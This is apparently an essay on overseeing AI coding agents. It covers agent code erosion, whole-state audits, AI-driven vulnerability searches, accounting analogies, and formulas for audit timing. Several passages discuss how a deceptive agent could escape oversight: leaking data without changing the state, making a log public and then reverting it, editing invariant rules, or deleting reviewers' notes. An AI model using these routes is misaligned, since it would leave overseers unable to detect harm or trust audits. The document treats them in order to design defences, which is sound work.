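Cyclomatic complexity (CC) is the number of independent paths through a function. Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with a CC of 2 and 25 lines, and one large function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines. The small functions have a total mass of 10 × 2 × √25 = 100 and the large one has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, so erosion is 200 ÷ 300, or 0.67. If adding the next feature to the large function raises it to a CC of 25 and 144 lines, its mass becomes 25 × √144 = 300 and erosion rises to 300 ÷ 400, or 0.75.

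Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025 and 2026, and took the same measurements at selected points in the histories of 473 Python repositories:

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

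The gap in growth per step is hard to interpret because each of the agent's steps adds a whole feature to a small, new program, which can shift these shares more than the same work would in a large, old repository. Still, the agents' programs were clearly worse after later steps than after earlier ones. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. The agent gave each of seven options its own nearly identical pair of branches instead of writing one shared helper. A reviewer who saw only one of those pairs being added would have had little reason to object.

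The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8 percent of the steps, and no agent got through all the steps of any problem. Tests from earlier steps still apply, so one early mistake can make every later step fail. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1 percent of the steps when only the tests for the newest requirements were counted. Across all the models, the pass rate on core tests, which cover what the requirements state explicitly, fell from 64.6 percent at the start to 35.5 percent at the end. The paper also cites EvoClaw, another 2026 benchmark in which agents build on their own earlier work, where pass rates fell from 80 to 38 percent.

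The experiment therefore doesn't show quality declining while every test passes, the pattern that would most worry an overseer who relies on tests. A team with these tests would have rejected most of the steps or sent them back for repair, and the programs might then have developed differently.

Instructions to avoid wasteful code improved the code's initial quality more than they slowed its decline. They lowered GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, but the share of steps at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. In most cases, quality still declined from the first step to the last. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved.

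Asking for a separate clean-up may work better, at least once. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes an experiment in which Codex and Claude Code were repeatedly asked to refactor a codebase, meaning to improve its structure without changing what it does. Complexity and technical debt fell sharply after the first request. Later requests brought little improvement, but the agents kept editing, adding code and making parts of the program more dependent on each other. A team that uses agents for clean-ups would have to measure the code after each pass to know when to stop.

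## What auditing the whole state finds and misses

Measuring a codebase after each clean-up is a limited form of whole-state audit. A full audit also checks data, settings and permissions, and looks for old faults as well as new ones.

### The steps of an audit

An audit has five steps:

1. Fix a snapshot, a copy of the state at one moment.
2. Write down what should hold in that state.
3. Search for places where it does not hold.
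4. Sort the findings by reproducing each one, removing duplicates and judging how serious it is.
5. Assign each remaining finding to someone who can repair it.

At the sports club, the second and third steps might go like this:

| What should hold | How the auditor searches | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Each email address has one row | Count the rows for each address | Some members have two |
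| Only current members can log in | Try a lapsed member's account on a copy of the service | The login succeeds |
| The log contains nothing private | Look for logged entries without an @ sign | Passwords that visitors typed by mistake |
| Only the manager can read the log | List the accounts that have access | Every staff account |

The last two findings are parts of one problem, so the auditor would report them together. The auditor can find the login fault by trying to log in once, without knowing which changes caused it.

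The snapshot has to show every part of the system as it was at the same moment. If the auditor copies the code at noon and the settings at five, and someone updates both in between, the copy pairs old code with new settings. The auditor could then miss a real fault or report one that the system never had.

### Searching 100 million lines at Facebook

An automatic audit can cover far more code than human inspectors can in the same time. In 2019, Facebook's security analyser, Zoncolan, could analyse more than 100 million lines in under 30 minutes on a 24-core server. At Fagan's inspection rates, a team of four would need about 5.9 million person-hours to inspect that much code.

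Zoncolan tracks user-controlled data and warns if it can reach a sensitive operation. When security engineers found a new kind of fault, they could often write a rule for it and search all the existing code for other instances. Zoncolan checked individual changes for only about a third of the fault categories it looked for in the whole codebase, because Facebook tested each category extensively before using it on changes and often had to filter out weaker warnings.

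Facebook found that Zoncolan detected 43.3 percent of the company's severe security bugs, more than either manual security reviews or reports from outsiders. This share appears to include bugs caught in diffs, so it doesn't measure whole-state auditing alone. Facebook also knew of about 11 bugs in Zoncolan's categories that the tool had missed. Neither figure can include undiscovered bugs.

### Old faults in mature code

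Zoncolan depends on rules that people write in advance. AI models can search more freely, and in 2026 several organisations published results from using them to search code that people had reviewed and tested for years. Much of this work used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected partners.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched programs for security faults. The model ranked a program's files by how likely they were to contain one, and separate agents then started from different files, beginning with the highest-ranked. Each agent read the code and ran the program to test suspected faults. A final agent checked whether each reported fault was real and important.

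The oldest fault they describe had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Finding it took a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. OpenBSD (2026) released a fix on March 25 for a fault that "could crash the kernel", the core of the operating system. The fix took three lines of code, according to heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9* (2026).

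Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing video, cost about $10,000 and found several faults, including one that was 16 years old. That fault was a case of activation, in which a mistake from 2003 became a security weakness when someone reorganised the code in 2010. Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical, but they say every human reviewer and automatic test since 2010 had missed it.

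Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes using the model to search the Firefox browser for security bugs. Version 150 fixed 271 bugs that the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug. It doesn't mean that the bug alone would be enough to take over the browser, because Firefox has several layers of defence. Two of the bugs that Mozilla made public were 15 and 20 years old. The 15-year-old bug depended on unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser, although each search had started from a single file.

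Before Mozilla published these ratings, SecurityWeek (2026) inferred from the advisories that many of the 271 bugs were probably minor, because only three entries credited Claude. Mozilla later explained that the advisories group bugs found internally under a few shared entries. SecurityWeek also quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no bug that "an elite human researcher" couldn't have found.

### How many findings were real

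Most of the faults that Carlini and colleagues discuss are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use. An automatic tool can confirm these by detecting the error as the program runs. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 findings from an earlier model, and all were real. Outside experts also checked the severity ratings in 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with 89 percent.

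Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what its models have found in open-source software. By November 2, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate findings and confirmed 6,009 of those reviewed (94.2 percent). According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed findings include duplicates, as well as real bugs that a project is unlikely to fix.

The share depends heavily on what counts as a success. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical and reviewers had assessed by May. Of these, 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent deserved a high or critical rating.

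VulnCheck, a security company, questions Anthropic's confirmation rate. Five months into the project, it counted 202 fixed findings in the public ledger, fewer than the number withdrawn or marked as duplicates. An unfixed finding may still be real, since repairs take time, but the duplicates mean there are fewer separate faults than confirmed findings.

In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026), who leads the development of the data-transfer program curl, describes receiving a report on a Mythos search of curl's 178,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described. The report also listed about twenty bugs as non-security problems, and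 few of these were false alarms.

Five findings are too few to estimate an error rate. The search also came after other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than those tools, but he considers AI analysers in general far better than older analysers.

### What the old faults say about review

These searches show that serious faults can survive years of review, testing and use. They can't show how well the reviewers did, because nobody counted the faults that review had stopped. The missing figure is

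catch rate = faults stopped ÷ (faults stopped + faults let through)

Suppose the 271 Firefox bugs were the only ones that reviewers let through. If the reviewers had stopped 271 others, their catch rate would be 50 percent, and if they had stopped 26,829, it would be 99 percent. The audit would find the same 271 bugs in both cases. Reviewers actually let through more than 271, since Mozilla had already fixed other bugs and expects to find more.

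The results also don't isolate the effect of scope. Compared with ordinary code review, the searches had a wider view, but they also had a new model, plenty of computing time and the ability to run tests. Anthropic says Mozilla found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. An audit may therefore find nothing only because the auditor wasn't good enough.

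A model of this quality might have caught many of the same bugs in the original diffs. Mozilla planned to scan changes as they arrived and expected this to work at least as well as scanning files, but had not yet tested it. The FFmpeg fault is stronger evidence for looking beyond the diff, because the change that made the original mistake dangerous came seven years later.

### Re-examining 435 changes to Linux

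In 2021, the developers of the Linux kernel re-examined the changes they had accepted from researchers at the University of Minnesota, after one of the university's research projects had damaged their trust. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the results:

| Result | Changes |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of repair | 39 |
| Already repaired by a later change | 25 |
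| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |
| Total | 435 |

About 9 percent of the changes still needed repair. Counting the 25 already repaired, almost 15 percent had a known fault. Unlike the AI searches, this exercise started from a known number of accepted changes, so it gives their fault rate. But it leaves out the faulty changes that reviewers rejected, so it doesn't give a catch rate either. It also has no comparison group, and other contributors' changes might have had just as many faults.

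The re-examination took a lot of work. A comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) notes that the official report thanks 85 developers. Another explains that they reviewed each proposed reversal separately, dropped it if the original change was sound, and otherwise kept it, adding a correct fix where appropriate. Sharma, in *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*, counts 37 reversals. One commenter would have undone all the suspicious changes at once and restored each only after someone cleared it. That would have been quicker, but it would have temporarily removed at least 349 correct changes.

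The developers audited selected changes rather than the whole kernel. They chose what to read by author, so they were not looking for faults in anyone else's code. They also had to know which email addresses the researchers had used. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) reports that the list of addresses had missed one, although none of the four patches sent from it were accepted into the kernel.

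### Harm that leaves no trace

Even a perfect auditor can't detect harm that makes no difference to the snapshot. Suppose two series of actions, one harmless and one harmful, both end in state s. An auditor who sees only s has the same evidence in both cases and must reach the same verdict.

An agent that uploads the members table or looks up every member's phone number leaves the rows unchanged. An agent could also tell all the members by email that the club is closing, and if the mail program keeps no copies, the club's systems would end up in the same state as before.

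An agent can also do harm and then undo the change that caused it. Suppose the agent makes the log public on Tuesday and private again on Friday. Audits on the Mondays before and after would find the same setting, and the cumulative diff between them would be empty, but strangers could have read the passwords for three days. Diff-scoped review could have caught the change on Tuesday, provided that it covered settings. More frequent whole-state audits would be more likely to catch the exposure, but they wouldn't reveal who had read the log.

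To detect such harms, a team needs a record of actions. Anthropic advises organisations defending their networks to keep comprehensive logs. The agent must not be able to edit the record, or it could remove the evidence along with the other traces. The record also has to cover the right actions, since a log of changed settings would not show that an agent had read the phone numbers.

### Who made a change, and why

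A snapshot can show that every staff account has access to the log, but not who chose that setting or whether they did so on purpose. Git history often makes code easier to trace, but many settings and database rows have no such record.

According to the University of Minnesota, its researchers had sent all their patches before August 2020 in good faith, and reviewers stopped the few patches from the disputed project. If that is true, the faulty changes the re-examination found were honest mistakes, but the Linux developers could not have told that from the code.

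### What the system is supposed to be

An auditor can call a state wrong only by comparing it with a description of what it should be. For memory errors, the same description applies to almost every program, which helps explain why automatic tools can confirm them so reliably. The high confirmation rates for AI searches may not carry over to audits of permissions or an organisation's own rules.

At the club, two rows for one email address are a fault if the club wants one row per person. If it wants one row for each period of membership, both rows are correct, and the fault is in the search, which was written to handle only one. The auditor can't determine from the database which the club intended. The three false alarms at curl had a similar cause. The report listed them as vulnerabilities, but curl's developers had documented the behaviour.

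Documentation can also help an auditor find real faults. Stenberg notes that AI analysers can spot code that contradicts its own comments or the published rules of a communication protocol. But a comment may be out of date, so an auditor can't tell from the contradiction alone whether the code or the comment is wrong.

A team can go further and build a requirement into the design. After several reports of the same type of fault, Mozilla changed Firefox so that this type could no longer occur by default, instead of repairing each instance separately. The logs of the AI search later showed many failed attempts to find such a fault.

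### More findings than repairs

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, and others sorted the reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers and can't expand their work like this.

By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12 percent. In its May update, it said that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow its reports. More than 31,000 of the candidates still awaited review by outside firms, and Anthropic says human checking is what limits how many it can report.

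Companies that repaired their own code moved faster. Anthropic says its Claude Security tool helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because these companies didn't have to go through volunteer maintainers and coordinated disclosure.

If audits produce 50 valid findings a week and a team can repair 20, the backlog grows by 30 a week and reaches 1,560 after a year. The team needs to sort the findings well because it will leave most of them unrepaired. Developers could ignore an unsorted backlog, as they mostly ignored Facebook's first nightly list.

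### Four kinds of evidence compared

The table shows where a reviewer could find evidence of different harms. "Yes" means the evidence is there, although a reviewer may still overlook it.

| Harm | Diff | Cumulative diff | Whole state | Record of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A password written into a new line of code | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it includes the text of edits |
| 200 small slowdowns | Only one at a time | Yes, by timing both versions | Only with a limit or an earlier measurement | No |
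| Request logging followed by a login page | Only half of the problem | If both came after the baseline | Yes | If it covers both edits |
| An old error that a new change triggers | Only the trigger | Only the trigger, if the error is older than the baseline | Yes, even before the trigger | Only the trigger |
| A server that an update missed | No | No | If the audit covers the servers | Yes, as a missing step |
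| Duplicate rows that no recent change touched | No | No | Yes | No |
| A log made public and then private again | If both changes went through review | No | No | Yes |
| Members' data read or sent elsewhere | No | No | No | Yes |

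## Using both kinds of check

Accountants faced a similar choice when an error had built up in a company's books over several years. They could measure either the part added that year or the whole error. In September 2006, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told companies to measure both.

### Twenty dollars or a hundred

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) gives the example of a company that overstated its expenses by $20 a year for five years, so its balance sheet, which lists what it owns and owes, now overstates a liability by $100. In each of the first four years, the company considered the error *immaterial*, meaning too small to affect a reasonable reader's judgement.

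Under the "rollover" method, the company counts only the $20 error in this year's income statement. Under the "iron curtain" method, it counts the whole $100 error on the balance sheet, whenever it arose. According to the business publication CFO, accountants had been using one method or the other for about 70 years.

The rollover method has the same weakness as diff-scoped review, because a company can judge a $20 error immaterial every year while the total keeps growing. SEC staff knew of companies whose errors had grown so large that correcting them in a single year would have distorted that year's results. Some of these companies had concluded that the errors should stay on the balance sheet forever.

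The iron curtain method misses an error that the correction itself can cause. Suppose the company removes the full $100 from the liability in the fifth year. The balance sheet is then right, so the method shows no error. But the company does this by subtracting $100 from that year's expenses, and only $20 of it belongs to that year, so the year's expenses are $80 too low.

| Fifth year | Rollover | Iron curtain |
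|---|---|---|
| The company leaves the error in place | $20 | $100 |
| The company corrects it all at once | $80 | $0 |

The staff therefore rejected using either method alone. A company has to measure the error both ways and adjust its accounts if either result is material. The cumulative figure isn't always the larger one. In the bulletin's other example, a company recorded $110 of this year's revenue last year and records $50 of next year's revenue this year. The balance sheet is wrong by $50, but this year's revenue is $60 too low, because it is missing the $110 and includes the extra $50.

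Keune and Johnstone (2009), in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108 Disclosures*, counted 355 companies that used the new guidance to disclose and correct 792 misstatements in about 15 months. Companies had knowingly tolerated some of these errors, but many also used the guidance to correct errors they had only just found. 24/7 Wall St.'s *From AAO Weblog* (2007) describes a company that had withheld too little tax in a foreign country from 1993 to 2006. The company estimated that it owed $5.1 million in tax and $6.0 million in interest, so the delay cost more than the original error.

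### Where the comparison with accounts fails

Accounting errors are all measured in dollars, so an accountant can add five errors of $20 or set an error of $50 against one of $110. Harms in code have no common unit. If an agent makes the club's booking page 5 milliseconds slower, adds a duplicate row to the members table and writes a password to the log, nobody can add these up and compare the total with a limit, so the club needs a separate limit for each kind of harm.

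Even when harms are measured in the same unit, the combined harm of several changes may differ from the sum of their separate harms. For example, adding the separate harms of the club's request logging and its login page would give zero, even though the two together cause harm.

The SEC's bulletin also concerns errors that a company has already found and must decide whether to correct, whereas someone overseeing an agent usually has to find the errors first. Measuring a known error by both methods takes less work than using both to look for unknown ones, and the bulletin doesn't cover how much checking to do.

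### How often to audit

Suppose a team reviews every change as it arrives and also audits the whole state every T days. Let A be the cost of one audit, r the number of faults that slip past review each day, and h the cost of each fault per day until an audit finds it. The best interval follows in a few steps:

1. Audits cost A/T per day.
2. A fault can arrive at any time between two audits, so on average it remains for T/2 days and costs hT/2.
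3. With r new faults a day, faults cost rhT/2 per day.
4. The total cost per day is C(T) = A/T + rhT/2.
5. This is lowest where its slope, −A/T² + rh/2, is zero.

Solving for T gives:

T = √(2A/(rh))

If an audit costs $2,000, one fault slips through each day and each fault costs $10 a day, the best interval is √(4,000/10) = 20 days. Other intervals cost more:

| Days between audits | Audits, per day | Faults, per day | Total per day |
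|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $400 | $25 | $425 |
| 10 | $200 | $50 | $250 |
| 20 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| 40 | $50 | $200 | $250 |
| 80 | $25 | $400 | $425 |

At the best interval, the team spends as much on audits as it loses to faults. Halving or doubling that interval raises the sum of the two by only 25 percent, so rough estimates of A, r and h are good enough.

If an audit costs $20 instead, the best interval is 2 days and the total falls to $20 a day. Cutting the cost of an audit to a hundredth therefore makes the best frequency ten times as high and cuts the total cost to a tenth. For an AI audit, A includes the cost of the time people spend checking the findings, so an audit that uses $20 of computing may cost more than $20.

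The same square root appears in other fields. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter on maintenance theory, derives it as an approximation for equipment that can fail unnoticed, and notes that it has the same form as a classic formula for how much stock to order at a time. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) derives it for long computing jobs that save their progress in case a machine fails. If failures come once an hour on average and each save delays the job by one second, the job should save about every 1.4 minutes.

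### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that every audit finds every fault. If each audit instead has a 50 percent chance of finding any fault, independently of earlier audits, a fault remains for an average of 1.5T days instead of 0.5T. The best interval in the $2,000 example then falls from 20 days to about 11.5, and the total cost rises from $200 a day to about $346. But if the auditor uses the same method each time and misses the same faults, extra audits waste money, and the team needs a different method.

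A missed fault also becomes part of the state the team believes is good. Saxena and colleagues describe a similar problem with saved progress. If an error takes longer to detect than the time between saves, the latest copy may already contain the error, so they recommend keeping more than one copy. A team that may need to undo an agent's work should likewise keep several audited states.

A fault keeps causing harm after it is found, until someone repairs it. If repairs take 30 days on average, the faults in the example cost an extra $300 a day (1 × $10 × 30), however often the team audits. Faster repairs would then save more than better-timed audits.

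The model does not apply to harm that is immediate and irreversible. If an agent sends private data to a stranger once every 100 days on average, at a cost of $50,000 each time, the average loss is $500 a day whether the team audits daily or yearly, because each audit comes after the leak. Only a check before the agent acts can prevent the loss.

Sometimes a fault leads to irreversible harm only after a delay, as when a door stays unlocked for a week before anyone tries it. *Inspection Policies* considers a standby generator that may fail unnoticed and is then useless in a power cut. One of its approaches is to choose the longest interval between inspections that keeps the probability of a dead generator within a fixed limit. If the generator fails about once in 1,000 days and repairs are quick, inspecting it every T days leaves a probability of about T/2,000 that it is dead at a random moment.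 A hospital that accepts a 1 percent risk therefore has to inspect it at least every 20 days. This calculation doesn't include the cost of an inspection, so it suits harm that nobody can put a price on.

Interacting harm changes the formula. Suppose single weaknesses do no harm, but each pair of them costs an average of g per day. At t days after an audit, there are about rt weaknesses and (rt)²/2 pairs. Averaged over the whole interval, the pairs cost gr²T²/6 per day, so:

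C(T) = A/T + gr²T²/6

T = ∛(3A/(gr²))

With A = $2,000, r = 1 and g = $6, the best interval is 10 days and the total is $300 a day. Waiting 20 days would raise the total by 67 percent, to $500 a day. Delay is riskier here than in the simple model because the number of pairs grows with the square of the time.

Even this version is optimistic, because it assumes that each audit removes every weakness. An audit before the club had a login page might have left the request logging in place, where it could interact with later changes. As such lines accumulate, r may rise and audits should become more frequent. In an example in *Inspection Policies* with a rising failure rate, the best gaps shrink from about 206 units of time before the first inspection to 102 before the second and 85 before the third.

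### Cumulative diffs from the last audited state

Between full audits, a team can compare each new state with the last audited one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends this method for medical devices. Makers of many devices must notify the agency before selling a new model and again before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) recommends that each time manufacturers change a device, they compare it with the version in their most recently cleared notification, because several small changes can together require a new notification. Manufacturers that make several changes at once should assess them separately and together.

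This method addresses accumulation, and it can expose an interaction between two changes if both came after the baseline. It takes much less work than reading everything. Mozilla's *Cargo Vet* describes a tool for checking the outside libraries a program uses. If someone has already audited one version of a library, a developer can audit only the changes between that version and a newer one. In an example from Mozilla's *Performing Audits*, accepting Mozilla's earlier audits reduces the work on one library from 2,033 lines to a 17-line diff.

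The real saving is smaller, because the auditor may have to read more than the 17 lines. Mozilla's *Audit Entries* requires the new version to preserve the properties in question, and warns that an auditor can't always confirm this without reading part of the old version. A cumulative diff also gets longer as changes pile up, and both people and AI reviewers do worse on large changes.

Moving the baseline too often also keeps reviewers from seeing some changes together. If a team reads a cumulative diff after every 20 changes and then starts a new one, each diff contains 190 pairs of changes, so five diffs contain only 950 of the 4,950 pairs among a hundred changes. The changes in each of the other 4,000 pairs never appear in the same diff. The team should therefore move the baseline only after auditing the whole state, not after approving a cumulative diff.

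A team that starts with unaudited code has no baseline. Cargo Vet lets developers exempt existing libraries, check new ones from then on, and work through the exemptions over time. This keeps the initial work manageable, but a fault in an exempt library remains until someone checks that library.

### Limits on total change

With a limit on total change, the team knows when a cumulative diff is no longer enough. For example, the club could require a full audit after 3,000 changed lines, 10 new permissions or 200 milliseconds of added delay, whichever comes first. Such limits mainly address accumulation, but they also keep each audit manageable and reduce the number of new changes that could interact before anyone looks at the whole.

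*Optimal Timing of Account Audits in Internal Control* applies this idea to company accounts. Managers choose the largest accumulated error they will tolerate between audits and how sure they want to be of staying below it. The method then gives the lowest audit frequency that meets both requirements. It uses estimates of how errors arise but does not require the full probability distribution.

A similar calculation works for the club's delay. Suppose each day's changes add 5 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the days are independent. The expected total reaches the 200-millisecond limit after 40 days, so waiting that long would give a substantial chance of exceeding it. After 16 days, the expected total is 80 milliseconds and its standard deviation is 40 (10 × √16), so the limit is three standard deviations away. The probability of being that far above the average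 is at most 1 in 10 for any distribution (Cantelli's inequality), so a club that accepts that risk can wait 16 days.

The main drawback is that an agent may reach the limit halfway through a useful task, and the team then has to run an audit or leave the task unfinished. Size limits also do little to catch faults that need only a few lines. The changes behind the club's login fault, for example, would barely count toward a limit of 3,000 lines.

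### Events that trigger an audit

Small changes to sensitive parts of a system call for a different rule. The US standards agency NIST has one for federal computer systems, which need an official's authorization to operate. According to NIST (2021), reviews of an authorization can follow a schedule or respond to events such as significant changes to the system, new threats, changes among suppliers, or a rise in problems found by monitoring. When an authorization comes up for renewal, the official can order a full review or one that targets particular safeguards.

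A team overseeing an agent could start an audit whenever a change touches permissions, login code, encryption or the audit tools themselves. This mainly addresses activation, because changes to access often make an old weakness reachable. Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 began with a change to database permissions, and an audit at that point could have rerun the queries that depended on those permissions. If the team builds and audits the resulting state before accepting the change, it can also prevent some irreversible harm.

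Deciding which changes count as significant is difficult. NIST defines a significant change as one likely to substantively affect security or privacy, but a reviewer may need to know the whole system to judge that. People may also avoid calling a change significant. In a comment on an earlier NIST draft, reproduced in OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009), Walter Houser wrote that many agencies had come to treat no change as significant, largely to avoid a new authorization, and warned that others might delay valuable upgrades. This is one practitioner's opinion, but an agent that learns to finish tasks quickly could have a similar incentive.

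Automatic triggers leave less room for such judgement. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) counts every software modification as a design change, even if the manufacturer calls it a patch or a tweak. A team's trigger could likewise depend on which files and settings a change affects, however the change is described. The trigger should also cover code that the sensitive parts rely on, such as the club's `find_member`.

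Broad audit triggers can be expensive. If an agent makes 200 changes a week and 5 percent of them start an audit, the team pays for ten audits a week. That comes to $20,000 if each audit costs $2,000, or $200 if each costs $20. If audits are expensive, the team would have to limit each one to the permissions or code that the change could affect.

### Written invariants checked on every state

Once a team has written an invariant as a test, a computer can check every new state with little extra work. Kubernetes is a system that runs programs on groups of machines, and its add-on Gatekeeper uses the same written rules for both kinds of check. Gatekeeper can reject a change that breaks a rule, and it also periodically audits existing settings for violations (Kubernetes, 2019).

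The documentation from Open Policy Agent, the project behind Gatekeeper, gives the example of a rule that every *namespace* (a named section of the system) must have a certain label. The audit finds four namespaces without it, including Gatekeeper's own. A check on new changes alone would have missed them unless someone edited them.

The audit also serves as a backup when the first check fails. By default, according to the project's introduction, Gatekeeper lets changes through without enforcing the rules if its change checker is down or unreachable, and Open Policy Agent relies on the audit to compensate. The system stays usable during the fault, but a harmful change can take effect before the next audit.

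By default, an audit runs every 60 seconds. It uses memory, sends requests to the central server and takes longer when there are more settings to check. Administrators can shorten it by checking only the types of object the rules mention. The report attached to each rule gives the full count of violations but, by default, lists at most 20 of them.

Written invariants can catch any of the four kinds of harm if someone has thought of the right rule. After every change, the club could have a program repeat the auditor's test login with a lapsed member's account, and the test would fail as soon as the five-line diff went in. The main drawback is the work of writing the rules and keeping them current. An outdated rule blocks good changes, and if the agent can edit the rules, it can make a bad state pass.

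### A record of suspicions

A reviewer may notice something that isn't serious enough to stop a change but would matter if something else happened later. The reviewer of the club's request logging could have written, "Unsafe if any page ever asks for a password." Someone reviewing the login page months later could then have seen the connection without reading the logging code. Such notes are especially useful for catching harmful interactions between changes, and they can also reveal a pattern of small, suspicious changes. Hills, Caspary and Stickland found that monitors do better when they carry information forward, which supports keeping these notes.

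Weak signs can add up to strong evidence. Suppose the odds that an agent is deliberately weakening the login system start at 1 to 1,000, and a reviewer sees a sign that is twice as likely if the agent is doing this than if it isn't. The odds rise to 2 to 1,000, which hardly justifies an investigation. Ten independent signs of this strength raise them to 1,024 to 1,000, or slightly better than even. If each reviewer forgets the earlier signs, none of them will estimate the odds at more than 2 to 1,000.

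This calculation holds only if the signs are independent. Ten notes that repeat one reviewer's misunderstanding provide no more evidence than one. A record can also bias later reviewers against a sound change or distract them from worries it doesn't list.

Accountants have some experience keeping such records. Companies that used the SEC's one-time correction had to disclose when and how each error arose, and that they had previously considered it immaterial. *Investors' Response to Revelations of Prior Uncorrected Misstatements* found that investors reacted negatively to these disclosures, so the errors that companies and auditors had let pass still mattered to them.

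Cargo Vet keeps a simpler record for software. Auditors can add notes to an entry or mark certain versions of a library as violating a requirement. The tool then rejects those versions even if a developer has put them on the list of exemptions.

The main drawback of keeping notes is the time it takes to read them. If reviewers add 50 notes a week, there will be 2,600 after a year, and few people will read them all. The team could attach each note to the code or setting it concerns, show it only when a change affects that part, and use each full audit to confirm or close old notes. For the login page, this would work only if the note were attached to incoming requests in general rather than to the file with the logging line. The agent under review shouldn't be able to delete notes about its own work.

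### What a combination costs

Suppose the team in the audit model's $2,000 example adds written invariants that cost $5 a day to run and catch three-quarters of the faults as soon as they arrive. The invariants miss 0.25 faults a day, so the best interval between full audits doubles from 20 days to 40.

| In addition to reviewing each change | Checks, per day | Faults, per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
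| Nothing | $0 | Rises by $10 every day | Keeps rising |
| Written invariants | $5 | Rises by $2.50 every day | Keeps rising |
| Full audit every 20 days | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Written invariants and a full audit every 40 days | $55 | $50 | $105 |

Without full audits, the faults that the invariants miss stay in the system. They cost $100 a day after 40 days and more than $900 a day after a year. Real losses would grow more slowly because users report some faults, but they are unlikely to report those they can't see, such as an open log.

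If a full audit costs only $20, the invariants save much less. The team would pay $20 a day with audits alone and $15 with both, so the invariants would save $5 a day, compared with $95 when audits were expensive. Cheap audits thus reduce the value of other checks against faults that do slow, reversible harm. They don't reduce the value of checking an action beforehand when it could email the members table to a stranger, because an audit the next day can't undo the leak.
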